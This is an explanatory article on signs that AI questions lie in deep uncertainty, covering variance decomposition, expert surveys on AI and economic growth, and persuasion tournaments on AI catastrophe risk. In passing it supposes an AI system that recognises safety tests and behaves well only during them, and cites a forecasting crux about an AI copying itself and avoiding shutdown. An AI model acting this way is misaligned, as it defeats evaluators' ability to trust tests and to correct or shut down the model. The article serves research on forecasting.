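# Diagnostic signs that a question about AI lies in deep uncertainty

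## What deep uncertainty is and what a sign of it must show

Deep uncertainty exists when experts, or the parties to a decision, do not know or cannot agree on how a system works, which probabilities to use, or how to value the outcomes. The term comes from policy analysis. Analysts distinguish it from ordinary uncertainty, in which people do not know the answer but share a way of assigning probabilities to it. For some questions about artificial intelligence (AI), forecasters can offer a probability that most informed people would accept, but for others they cannot. Nobody can directly observe how deep an uncertainty is, so people have to sort these questions by observable features of the question itself or of the answers people give. A feature that counts as evidence of deep uncertainty is called a diagnostic sign.

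Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, wrote the definition now in general use, as part of a study of long-range planning for the American research organisation RAND. They took the phrase from a 2001 talk by the economist Kenneth Arrow about the position of climate policymakers, and gave it an exact meaning. On their definition, uncertainty is deep when the list below has at least one item that analysts do not know, or that the people who share a decision cannot agree on:

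1. the models that describe how the variables in a system act on one another;
2. the probabilities to attach to the main variables and parameters in those models;
3. how desirable the various outcomes would be.

The wording has changed little since. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an undated introduction to the field, has the same three parts, with "experts or stakeholders" in place of analysts and parties. Another version lists the outside forces acting on the system, the system's workings and boundaries, and the outcomes of interest with their relative importance. It does not list probabilities separately, though doubt about the outside forces or the workings can easily remove the basis for assigning them.

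The two verbs, "know" and "agree", cover different situations. A lone planner with no model of the system does not know how it works, while a committee whose members are each confident in a different model cannot agree. The committee's uncertainty is deep even if no member feels unsure. Doubt about which model is right is called structural uncertainty, and doubt about the numbers inside an agreed model is called parametric uncertainty. People can still disagree about values when everything else is settled. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast but weigh security against innovation differently.

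Deep uncertainty lies toward the far end of a scale that runs from complete certainty to total ignorance. *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) divides the scale into determinism, the unattainable ideal of knowing everything exactly; statistical uncertainty; scenario uncertainty; recognised ignorance; and total ignorance, where people do not even know what they are missing. *Deep Uncertainty* (Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, 2013) puts five levels between the two extremes. At level 1, people admit a small doubt but do not measure it. At level 2, they can attach probabilities to the alternatives, and at level 3, they can only rank them by likelihood. Levels 4 and 5 count as deep uncertainty. At level 4, people can list the alternatives but not rank them, and at level 5, they cannot even list them. Research does not always reduce uncertainty, because learning more about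 a complicated process can reveal uncertainties that nobody had noticed.

### A die, a rain forecast and an economy

Deep uncertainty is different from wide uncertainty, though the two are easy to confuse. Nobody can predict the next throw of a fair die, and research won't help, because the uncertainty comes from variation in the throws and not from a gap in anyone's knowledge. Yet everyone accepts the same model and the same probability of one in six for each face, and a casino can price bets on it exactly. A die with a thousand faces would make the uncertainty much wider but no deeper, because everyone would still agree on the model and the probabilities.

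The probability of rain is harder to determine because forecasters cannot read it off a symmetrical object. But the event is precisely defined, and they can compare their forecasts with what fell. Live Science's *What does a weather report of 30% chance of rain mean?* explains that the percentage is the probability of at least 0.01 inch of precipitation at a given location. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared forecasts with outcomes for 42 places in the United States over 14 months. It tested whether the forecasts were calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast turned out wet, and likewise for other percentages. Near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. Those below 30% or above 90% were not, and the forecasts as a whole overstated the chance of rain, most of all in the warm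 months. The uncertainty is still level 2 rather than deep, because thousands of known outcomes let Bickel and Kim measure this bias, and forecasters could then correct it.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked how fast the American economy will grow from 2045 to 2049. They surveyed economists, AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists who were exceptionally accurate in past forecasting tournaments. Their survey is a good introduction to the vocabulary of forecasting.

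Elicitation means asking people for probabilities, dates or quantities by a set procedure. Here the procedure included background information, historical data and exact criteria for settling each question later, and respondents needed eight hours on average. When someone's numbers were inconsistent, for instance when the probabilities of a set of exclusive scenarios did not add up to one, the researchers asked for a correction. These steps make the answers coherent, but the respondents may still not be typical, because only 147 of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted (about 3%) finished.

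For some questions, respondents gave a 10th, a 50th and a 90th percentile instead of a single number. Someone whose 10th percentile for growth is 1% thinks there is a one in ten chance that growth will be below 1%. They think growth is equally likely to be above or below their 50th percentile, or median. The three numbers are points on a forecast distribution, which is the range of outcomes a person considers possible and the likelihood of each.

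A conditional forecast assumes that some other event has happened. Karger and colleagues described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists' median forecast for economic growth in 2045–2049 was 2.5% a year with no assumption about AI, and 3.5% in the rapid scenario. Their typical 10th and 90th percentiles for that scenario were 1.0% and 7.0%. An economy growing at 1% a year doubles in about seventy years, and one growing at 7% doubles in about ten. The AI experts' median forecast for the same scenario was 5.3%.

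Conditional and unconditional forecasts have to fit together. In expected values,

overall growth = P(slow) × growth if slow + P(moderate) × growth if moderate + P(rapid) × growth if rapid,

where P stands for the probability of each scenario. On average the economists gave the rapid scenario 14%. One extra percentage point of growth in that scenario therefore lifts the overall figure by only about 0.14 of a point (roughly, because medians do not combine as neatly as averages do). An unremarkable headline forecast can sit on top of a conditional question to which the same people give a very wide range of answers.

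The source of the experts' disagreement pushes this question toward deep uncertainty. The width of the range alone would not, just as a die with a thousand faces would not be deeply uncertain. Karger and colleagues traced most of the experts' differences over the long-run economy to different beliefs about what highly capable AI does to an economy, and less to different beliefs about how soon such AI arrives, so the dispute is about the model. No earlier economy has had such AI, so nobody can check these forecasts against past outcomes as Bickel and Kim did for rain forecasts. An informed person who rejects someone else's probability therefore has no agreed procedure for settling the matter. This difficulty remains even though the respondents all gave numbers, and even if every question can be given a probability, as a serious objection holds.

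### What exactly gets the label

Deep uncertainty should be judged for a question in a particular wording, including its time period and assumptions. Topics such as "AI" or "AI and the economy" are too loose to classify. In the same survey, respondents also forecast American growth for 2025 to 2029 with no assumption about AI, and the median in every group was 2.4% or 2.5%. Government agencies routinely forecast growth over such periods and learn within a few years how accurate they were. The question about 2045–2049 in a world of rapid progress has the same subject and unit of measurement, but it belongs much further along the scale of uncertainty.

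The label also needs a date. In November 2025, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that their median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by 2040. A single accepted proof could answer this question years before the deadline, and any 2025 judgment of how deep the uncertainty was would then no longer apply.

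Whether uncertainty is deep also depends on who is deciding and what they need to know, because the definition refers to the parties to a decision. A finance ministry drawing up next year's budget can use a growth forecast of 2.5% and adjust it in the autumn. If the same ministry is setting pension rules for people who will retire in 2050, it needs a forecast that reaches that far and cannot wait for it. An agency whose staff all trust one model may easily agree on a probability, but the uncertainty is deep for the parliament that has to approve the agency's plan, because some of its members reject the model outright.

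### Five signs, and two ways for a sign to mislead

Five features can be signs that a question lies in deep uncertainty. Experts may still disagree widely after exchanging arguments and seeing new evidence. Formal models that all look reasonable may give conflicting answers. People's answers may change with the wording or response format even though the question is about the same thing, which would suggest that they have no firm estimate. Forecasters may not agree on a reference class, meaning a set of comparable past cases from which to take a starting frequency. Finally, there may be nothing observable in the next few years that would settle the question or bring the opposing sides closer together.

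Several of these can occur at once. Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mostly mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the review and the human researchers checked it, so it is best read as a summary of other people's findings. According to the review, people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing. Framing the question differently, even under the same definition of AGI, moves the estimates by ten to fifteen years. AGI has no precedent, which limits the use of historical analogies, and the field has no forecasts with known outcomes against which to check anyone's calibration.

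All five signs concern models and probabilities, and none directly measures disagreement about values. A question can therefore show none of the signs and still be deeply uncertain in the sense of Lempert and colleagues, because the parties want different things.

A sign is evidence of deep uncertainty only if it appears more often on deeply uncertain questions than on questions that are merely hard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wide disagreement appears on 80 of every 100 deeply uncertain questions and on 40 of every 100 hard but ordinary ones. Finding wide disagreement then doubles the odds that the uncertainty is deep, so someone who started at even odds should move to two to one, a probability of about 67%, which is useful but far from proof. If disagreement appeared equally often on both kinds of question, it would carry no information about which kind a question was, however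 heated it was. Nobody has a list of questions for which we know how deep the uncertainty is, so the real frequencies are a matter of judgment.

One error is the false alarm, when a sign appears on a question that is hard but not deeply uncertain. Experts may disagree widely because some of them have misread the question, or because they have not yet seen data that would quickly bring them together. An analyst who treats such a question as deeply uncertain throws away a usable probability. If planners then use the method that Lempert and colleagues propose for deep uncertainty, they test their strategies against hundreds to millions of computer-generated scenarios and look for one that does tolerably well in most of them. Such a strategy usually performs less well in the likely case than one designed for that case.

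The opposite error is a miss, in which no sign appears because the experts share a mistaken confidence. Before the rail tunnel under the English Channel opened in 1994, most studies of its future traffic left out competition from cheap airlines and price cuts by ferry operators. The studies greatly overestimated the tunnel's revenue, and twenty years after it opened, it still carried fewer passengers than they had predicted. Comparing the studies could not have exposed an omission they shared. Misses are harmful because planners then fit a policy closely to one expected future, and such a policy can fail badly when something else happens. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that relying on predictions in these conditions can undermine trust as well as hinder good decisions.

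If analysts treat even modest disagreement among experts as a sign of deep uncertainty, they will miss fewer deeply uncertain questions but raise more false alarms. A stricter threshold does the reverse. The right threshold depends on which mistake would do more harm in the decision at hand. No threshold for disagreement, however low, will catch a question on which the experts all agree and are all wrong. For that, analysts have to look beyond the spread of opinion, for example at whether the experts have any comparable past cases to base their confidence on.

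## How far experts' forecasts are spread

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual economic growth over the next decade run from about 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). This wide range is weak evidence of deep uncertainty, because its ends are the two most extreme published answers, which may be far from all the others. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen forecasts, of which twelve are below three percentage points and the other two are 18 and 30. The list also mixes forecasts of total output with forecasts of productivity. The forecast of 30 came from a model whose lead author has said that he does not personally expect the American economy to grow that fast over the next ten years.

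Experts' best guesses about a quantity don't show how sure each expert is. Suppose ten economists give best guesses for growth that range from 2% to 6%. If each also thinks anything from −3% to 11% is quite possible, their guesses differ by less than their margins of error, and they could probably agree on one wide distribution. But if each is sure of the answer to within a percentage point, many of them must consider their colleagues' answers nearly impossible.

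### Splitting the variance in two

A standard result in probability, the law of total variance, separates these two cases. Variance is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Imagine picking one expert at random and then drawing an outcome at random from that expert's forecast distribution. Over many repetitions, the outcomes have this variance:

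total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means.

The average variance of the experts' individual forecasts measures within-forecaster uncertainty, or how wide a range of outcomes each expert expects. The variance of the forecasts' means measures between-forecaster disagreement, or how far apart the experts' central expectations are.

If two experts expect growth of 2% and 6%, each with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, each expert's own variance is 1² = 1. Their means lie 2 points either side of the 4% average, so the variance of the means is 2² = 4. The total variance is 5, and disagreement makes up 80% of it. If the means stayed the same but each standard deviation were 4 points, each expert's own variance would be 16 and the total would be 20, so disagreement would make up only 20%.

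The 80% pattern points toward deep uncertainty. If the distributions are normal (bell-shaped), the expert who expects 2% gives growth of 6% or more a probability of about 1 in 30,000, while the other expert gives it 50%. Two people with the same model and the same data would rarely disagree this much. The experts probably have different models, and anyone acting on their advice has no agreed probability to use. In the 20% pattern, the expert who expects 2% gives growth of 6% or more a probability of about 16%. A planner could average the two distributions without either expert objecting much.

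The share of variance that comes from disagreement can mislead when read without the size of the variance. Disagreement was 4 in both examples, and the share differed only because the experts' confidence did. A low share also does not rule out deep uncertainty, which by definition includes cases where people do not know how a system works as well as cases where they cannot agree. If nobody has a usable model, every expert may sensibly give a very wide range, which makes the share low. A high share is therefore stronger evidence for deep uncertainty than a low share is against it.

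Forecasters answer a yes-or-no question with one probability instead of a range. The same formula works if yes counts as 1 and no as 0, which gives a forecast with probability p a variance of p × (1 − p). On the Millennium Prize question, Murphy and colleagues found that a quarter of their experts gave a probability of at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. If half of a group said 81% and the other half 30%, disagreement would make up only about 26% of the variance, though the two halves would bet very differently. A share of 26% on a yes-or-no question can therefore reflect a sharper split than the same share on a question about a quantity.

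### Economists' uncertainty and their disagreement

Karger and colleagues ran their survey from October 2025 to February 2026. After removing people who did not meet their criteria, they were left with 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They usually group the company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts".

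The three scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030, whether or not businesses have adopted it. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid one, AI outperforms all freelance programmers and shortens years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

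For growth and several other outcomes, respondents gave their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles twice, once with no assumption about AI and once assuming the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues fitted a smooth distribution to each set of three numbers. They then worked out what each person must expect in the slow and moderate scenarios, taken together, for all the answers to be consistent. For some people no consistent answer existed, and the researchers left them out of this analysis. They split the remaining variance into four parts:

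- **Uncertainty within scenarios:** how unsure each forecaster is about the outcome even when the scenario is known.
- **Disagreement within scenarios:** how far apart the forecasters' expectations are for the same scenario.
- **Uncertainty between scenarios:** how much variance arises because each forecaster does not know which scenario will happen.
- **Disagreement between scenarios:** how much variance arises because forecasters give the scenarios different probabilities.

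Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented forecasters of economic growth:

| Forecaster | Scenario | Probability | Mean growth | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rapid | 40% | 8.0% | 0.9 |
| A | Slow or moderate | 60% | 2.0% | 0.6 |
| B | Rapid | 10% | 6.0% | 0.9 |
| B | Slow or moderate | 90% | 2.4% | 0.6 |

A considers rapid progress four times as likely as B does, so A's forecast gets 80% of the weight in that scenario. The combined mean is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6%. The same method gives 2.24% for slow or moderate progress. The average probability of the rapid scenario is 25%, so the variance between scenarios is 0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)², or about 5.4. The total variance is about 6.0, and differences between scenarios account for 89% of it.

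A's and B's uncertainty about which scenario will happen accounts for 78% of the total, and their disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities accounts for 11%. Within the scenarios, uncertainty contributes 7.8% and disagreement 3.1%. A and B have fairly similar views of how AI would affect growth and differ mainly over how likely rapid progress is.

The real economists' forecasts have a very different pattern. For growth up to 2030, uncertainty within scenarios makes up 78.7% of the variance and disagreement within scenarios 16.1%. Uncertainty between scenarios adds 4.9%, and disagreement between them only 0.3%. Economists differ from one another, but their differences are modest compared with how unsure most of them are of their own forecasts.

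Forecasts of labour force participation are an exception. The participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and in the United States it was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The table gives disagreement within scenarios as a share of total variance, from the results of Karger and colleagues:

| Group | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
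|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 16% | 19% | 12% | 40% |
| AI experts | 14% | 31% | 16% | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 11% | 18% | 15% | 25% |
| General public | 18% | 29% | 22% | 41% |

In every group, disagreement accounts for a larger share of the variance for 2050 than for 2030. Among AI experts, its share for participation is 62%, close to the 80% pattern. When asked to assume rapid progress, a quarter of these experts gave a median forecast for 2050 of 44% or lower, and another quarter gave one of at least 61%, a figure just below today's rate. The difference between 44% and 61% is about 46 million people in today's adult population of about 270 million.

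These shares are rough. The group of AI experts was small, and the researchers dropped about 24% of its forecasts on participation in 2050 as inconsistent. For growth, they capped the distributions at 10% a year so that a few extreme answers would not dominate the variance. But a quarter of the AI experts gave a median of 10% or more for 2050 in the rapid scenario. The cap therefore removes some of the disagreement between those who expect explosive growth and those who don't, so the 31% in the table may be too low.

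### Do people disagree about AI or about economics?

Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham's answer: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, people who expect enormous growth and people who expect very little would mostly agree about what a given level of AI does to an economy, but disagree about how fast AI will improve.

Cunningham's list of forecasts gives this view some support. The lowest forecast assumes that AI will affect 4.6% of the economy's tasks within ten years, while the forecast of 18 points assumes that machines will be able to do all tasks within twenty years. But the 4.6% is partly an economic assumption, because it is the share of tasks that AI could affect (20%) multiplied by the share of those that firms could profitably automate (23%).

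Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. In the economists' growth forecasts for 2030, disagreement within scenarios is about fifty times as large as disagreement over the scenarios' probabilities. They also have evidence that does not depend on splitting the variance. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability forecast only slightly higher growth than the rest, and the two groups' distributions overlapped heavily.

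Economists disagree about AI, even though the figure is only 0.3%. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. This disagreement contributes little to the variance in growth because the economists expect growth to be similar across the scenarios. Their median forecasts for 2030 were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. In the invented example, the gap between scenarios was more than five points, so a difference in probabilities mattered far more.

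Karger and colleagues admit that some of what they count as disagreement about economics may be disagreement about AI. Each scenario combines progress in mental work with progress in robotics, so two people who assume "rapid progress" may imagine different AI capabilities. One may also assume that AI only just reaches the rapid scenario, while the other assumes it goes far beyond it. The researchers think the effect is small, because people whose written explanations departed from the scenarios mostly made the same change, assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

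Forecasts for 2050 have a more serious problem, because the scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 but not over the following twenty years. Two people who both assume slow progress until 2030 may expect very different AI in 2045, and the method counts any resulting difference as disagreement about economics. Of the AI experts' 62% on participation, about 52 percentage points come from the slow and moderate scenarios, which leave the most room for AI to change after 2030. Those scenarios also carry most of the probability, so the figure is suggestive at best. The case against Cunningham is strong for the economists' forecasts up to 2030 but much weaker for 2050.

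The two sides also describe different people. Cunningham compares published forecasts, including the most extreme ones. Karger and colleagues measure disagreement among the people who answered their survey, and they say their sample may not include those in the AI industry with the most extreme beliefs about capabilities. Economists could disagree with each other mainly about economics even if they disagree with the leaders of AI companies mainly about AI.

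### Why the LEAP experts look more divided

For the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), Murphy and colleagues survey the same people every month to track how their views change and later check who was right. Their first report covers three surveys, the earliest from June 2025. The panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Respondents could earn prizes for accuracy, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

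Across all the questions that let forecasters express uncertainty, disagreement among the experts made up 51% of the variance in their forecasts. One question was about the share of American working hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. The middle half of the experts' medians ran from 9% to 30%. The typical expert's own 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%, so the experts disagreed about as much as each doubted their own answer. Disagreement made up 47% of the variance on this question.

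LEAP's 51% is about three times the figure for the economists' growth forecasts. The difference in how the variance was divided cannot explain this, because adding both kinds of disagreement in Karger and colleagues' results still gives only about 16%. A general tendency to disagree among LEAP's experts is also an unlikely explanation. When the LEAP panel answered a shortened version of Karger and colleagues' survey in February 2026, the middle half of the experts' medians for growth up to 2030 ran only from 2.2% to 3.1%, while their typical 10th and 90th percentiles were 0.6% and 5.1%. Assuming normal distributions, a rough calculation from these figures puts disagreement at about 13% of the variance.

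The subject of the questions better explains the spread. Economists have decades of data on growth, which has stayed within a fairly narrow band. The first LEAP surveys covered things that barely existed, such as the percentage of ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, which Murphy and colleagues estimated at 0.27% when they wrote the question. A forecaster who starts near zero has to estimate how fast the number will climb, and reasonable estimates lead to very different answers a few years later.

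The format of the answers also changed. The first LEAP surveys asked for 25th and 75th percentiles, so the researchers had to infer the outer half of each person's distribution from a fitted curve, which they say may be less reliable in the tails. If the curves are too narrow, the share of disagreement comes out too high. But Karger and colleagues also got a result near one half when they asked for 10th and 90th percentiles. When they pooled their economists and AI experts, disagreement within scenarios reached 52% for participation in 2050.

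LEAP's results also show why disagreement's share of the variance needs to be read together with the overall spread. The experts forecast what percentage of sales of newly approved American drugs will come from drugs discovered with AI. For 2027, disagreement made up 59% of the variance, but the middle half of the pooled distribution ran only from 1.1% to 6.8%. For 2040, disagreement made up less of the variance, 52%, but the middle half ran from 8.4% to 53.8%, which makes that forecast much harder to plan around.

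Forecasts sometimes differ only because respondents interpret the question differently. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about the use of AI in school lessons because respondents had understood it in opposing ways. If they had kept it, the disagreement would have been a false sign of deep uncertainty.

### Agreement that comes from a shared anchor

People who start from the same number tend to stay near it, which psychologists call anchoring. Forecasters who share an anchor will give similar forecasts even if none of them has a good reason for confidence. Karger and colleagues displayed the historical record prominently on the screen where respondents entered their forecasts, and suggest that this may have pulled the answers toward past values. When respondents were not asked to assume anything about AI, the median forecasts for growth up to 2030 were almost identical in every group.

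An anchor can also be wrong. When Murphy and colleagues asked about generative AI at work, they told the whole panel that people were already using it in about 2% of working hours. A later version of the study behind this figure gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the midpoint is right, every forecaster started from about half the true value. As in the Channel Tunnel studies, comparing the forecasts could not have revealed this error.

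Researchers can reveal some of the hidden doubt by asking people to imagine conditions that make the anchor less useful. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, assuming the rapid scenario raised the standard deviation of the economists' pooled growth forecasts for 2030 by about a third, from 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points. For 2050, disagreement between economists made up about 16% of the variance in their growth forecasts within the slow and moderate scenarios and, the detailed results imply, about 41% within the rapid scenario. The overall figure of 19% is close to the lower share because economists think rapid progress is unlikely, so it greatly understates the disagreement facing someone who needs to plan for rapid progress.

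A more direct test would be to show the historical record to a random half of the respondents. If the other half's forecasts were much further apart, seeing the record would explain part of the agreement. The test would not remove anchors that respondents already have, such as an economist's knowledge that American growth has long been near 2%. Such knowledge is useful if the future resembles the past, but whether it will is the point in dispute when the question is about an economy transformed by AI.

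### Who counts as an expert

Researchers can create or remove measured disagreement by choosing whom to survey, even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every economist expects growth of 2.5% and every AI engineer expects 8%, and that each person's forecast has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A survey of economists alone would show no disagreement. With equal numbers of economists and engineers, disagreement would account for 88% of the variance in the pooled forecast, and with nine economists for every engineer it would account for 73%.

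Murphy and colleagues found small and rarely significant differences between computer scientists, economists, company employees and policy researchers. Karger and colleagues found more disagreement within groups than between them. But some groups disagree internally much more than others. On participation in 2050, disagreement within the group made up 25% of the variance among superforecasters, 40% among economists and 62% among AI experts. An analyst who had asked only superforecasters would have seen mild disagreement and missed the strong sign of deep uncertainty among AI experts.

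The superforecasters' figure may be lower because they are better at recognising how little anyone knows, and so give wider ranges. Or they may have learned similar habits, such as starting from historical frequencies, in which case their agreement comes from another shared anchor. Their record of accuracy comes largely from geopolitical questions, so we cannot use it to tell which explanation is right for forecasts of the American workforce in 2050.

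Some invited experts are more likely to respond than others. In LEAP, 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with using resources to do the most good, compared with 14% of the group the researchers wanted to represent. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of that group but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave underrepresented people more weight to correct for this, and their main results barely changed. This correction works if the laboratory employees who responded think like those who did not, but it cannot add a view that no respondent holds.

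Analysts can limit these problems by choosing the relevant groups before they see any forecasts, and by calculating the share of disagreement for each group as well as for the combined sample. If the share is high only in the combined sample, the dispute is between professions, and its measured size depends on how many people the researchers included from each one. A high share within every group is stronger evidence of deep uncertainty, because changing the mix of experts would not remove it.

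## Whether disagreement survives argument and new evidence

Disagreement that lasts after experts share what they know is stronger evidence of deep uncertainty than disagreement in a single survey, which measures how far apart their forecasts are but not why. Suppose an economist has seen wage data, an engineer has seen test results, and neither has seen the other's evidence. If they share it, their forecasts should move closer together. If the forecasts stay as far apart as before, sharing information has not removed the cause, which may be that the two have different models of how AI affects work.

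In the invented example used earlier, finding wide disagreement doubled the odds of deep uncertainty. Suppose the experts then exchange arguments and data, and wide disagreement remains on 70 of every 100 deeply uncertain questions but on only 10 of every 100 ordinary ones. Lasting disagreement then multiplies the odds by seven, so someone who began at even odds should be about 88% confident that the uncertainty is deep. This inference holds only if the exchange was real, because experts who never hear each other's reasons, or who see only irrelevant evidence, will keep disagreeing about ordinary questions too.

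### Aumann's agreement theorem

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people who meet certain conditions cannot knowingly disagree about a probability. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper about decisions that any one member of a group can take alone, gives the theorem informally. It has three conditions:

1. Both people have the same prior, meaning the probability they would give before seeing any private evidence.
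2. Both revise that probability by Bayes' rule, which fixes how far a piece of evidence should move it.
3. Their current probabilities are common knowledge, and so is their rationality. Each knows the other's figure, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

Under these conditions, their current probabilities must be equal. They don't have to show each other their evidence, because each person's probability is a clue to what that person has seen.

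Two forecasters might both start at 50% on whether an AI system will pass an exam. Each then privately reads a different test report, and such reports are right 80% of the time. If one report is favourable and the other unfavourable, the forecasters move to 80% and 20%. When they announce these figures, each can work out what the other has read. The reports cancel out, and both forecasters return to 50%. If both reports are favourable, both forecasters announce 80% and then move to 94%, because two independent favourable reports are stronger evidence than one.

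According to the same paper, some people doubt that the theorem applies to practical disagreements. Real people may well have different priors, and it is hard to make everyone's honest probability common knowledge.

Different priors alone can keep a disagreement going for a long time. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

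The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Someone who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1, and someone who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 moves them to 90% and 50%, so they are still 40 percentage points apart. A second, equally strong piece of evidence moves them to about 99% and 90%. Enough strong evidence does bring people's estimates closer, but on a question about 2100, very little of it may arrive before someone has to decide.

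People with different models also disagree about the likelihood ratios. Suppose an AI system passes every safety test. This will reassure someone who thinks a dangerous system would usually fail, but it will hardly change the mind of someone who thinks a dangerous system would recognise the tests and behave well. The same result can therefore widen their disagreement.

Both of these causes make uncertainty deep, but motives can prolong a dispute that the evidence has already settled. People may report a probability they do not believe, or ignore evidence when accepting it would be against their interests.

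### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which also runs LEAP, gave experts and superforecasters incentives to persuade each other in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 forecasters estimated the probabilities of catastrophes from AI and other causes. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute, they went through four stages, working in teams to refine their forecasts and written arguments. FRI offered prizes for good arguments as well as for accuracy. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy, so for years after 2030 participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and closer predictions earned higher scores.

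These were the median forecasts on AI at the end of the tournament:

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

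After months of discussion, the experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that neither group had persuaded the other much, even though the two often agreed about what AI would do in the short term. Neither group could later point to a better record, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found them about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

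In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked some of the participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. If the groups had disagreed only about when AGI would arrive, this assumption should have brought their estimates close together. The experts' estimate was still six times as high, and the gap in percentage points had grown, which suggests that the groups disagree about what AGI would do. However, only about twenty AI experts answered, and the survey defined extinction differently from the tournament.

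The tournament itself could also explain the lack of convergence. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before. Even clever people might not have been able to absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

### Eight weeks of argument about one question

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues tried again with fewer people and one main question. They used an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 11 "skeptics" (nine superforecasters and two subject experts) and 11 "concerned" participants, all experts found through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video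 calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse in which the world's population stays below 1 million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

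How much of the gap closed depends on how one measures it. In percentage points, it shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9. But the concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 210 times at the end. That is a reduction of only 8% on a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios this large. Argument was also not the only cause of the change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public paid more attention to AI risk after the release of the language model GPT-4.

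A probability of 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 830, so moving a sceptic from there to 50% would take evidence about 830 times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that is not. If the groups differ mainly in their priors, that would explain why eight weeks of discussion left them so far apart.

Rosenberg and colleagues examined four explanations for the gap. They found moderate evidence against an explanation like Alexander's, that participants had made too little effort, knew too little or misunderstood each other. Each participant spent 25 to 100 hours on the project, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, during the project and in later surveys.

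The researchers also considered whether the groups expected different things to happen soon. Participants proposed cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100, and most of these would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers paired each sceptic with each concerned participant and calculated how much they could expect the answer to narrow the gap between the pair's forecasts. For the median pair, it would shrink by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the disagreement therefore had little to do with the near-term indicators in the study.

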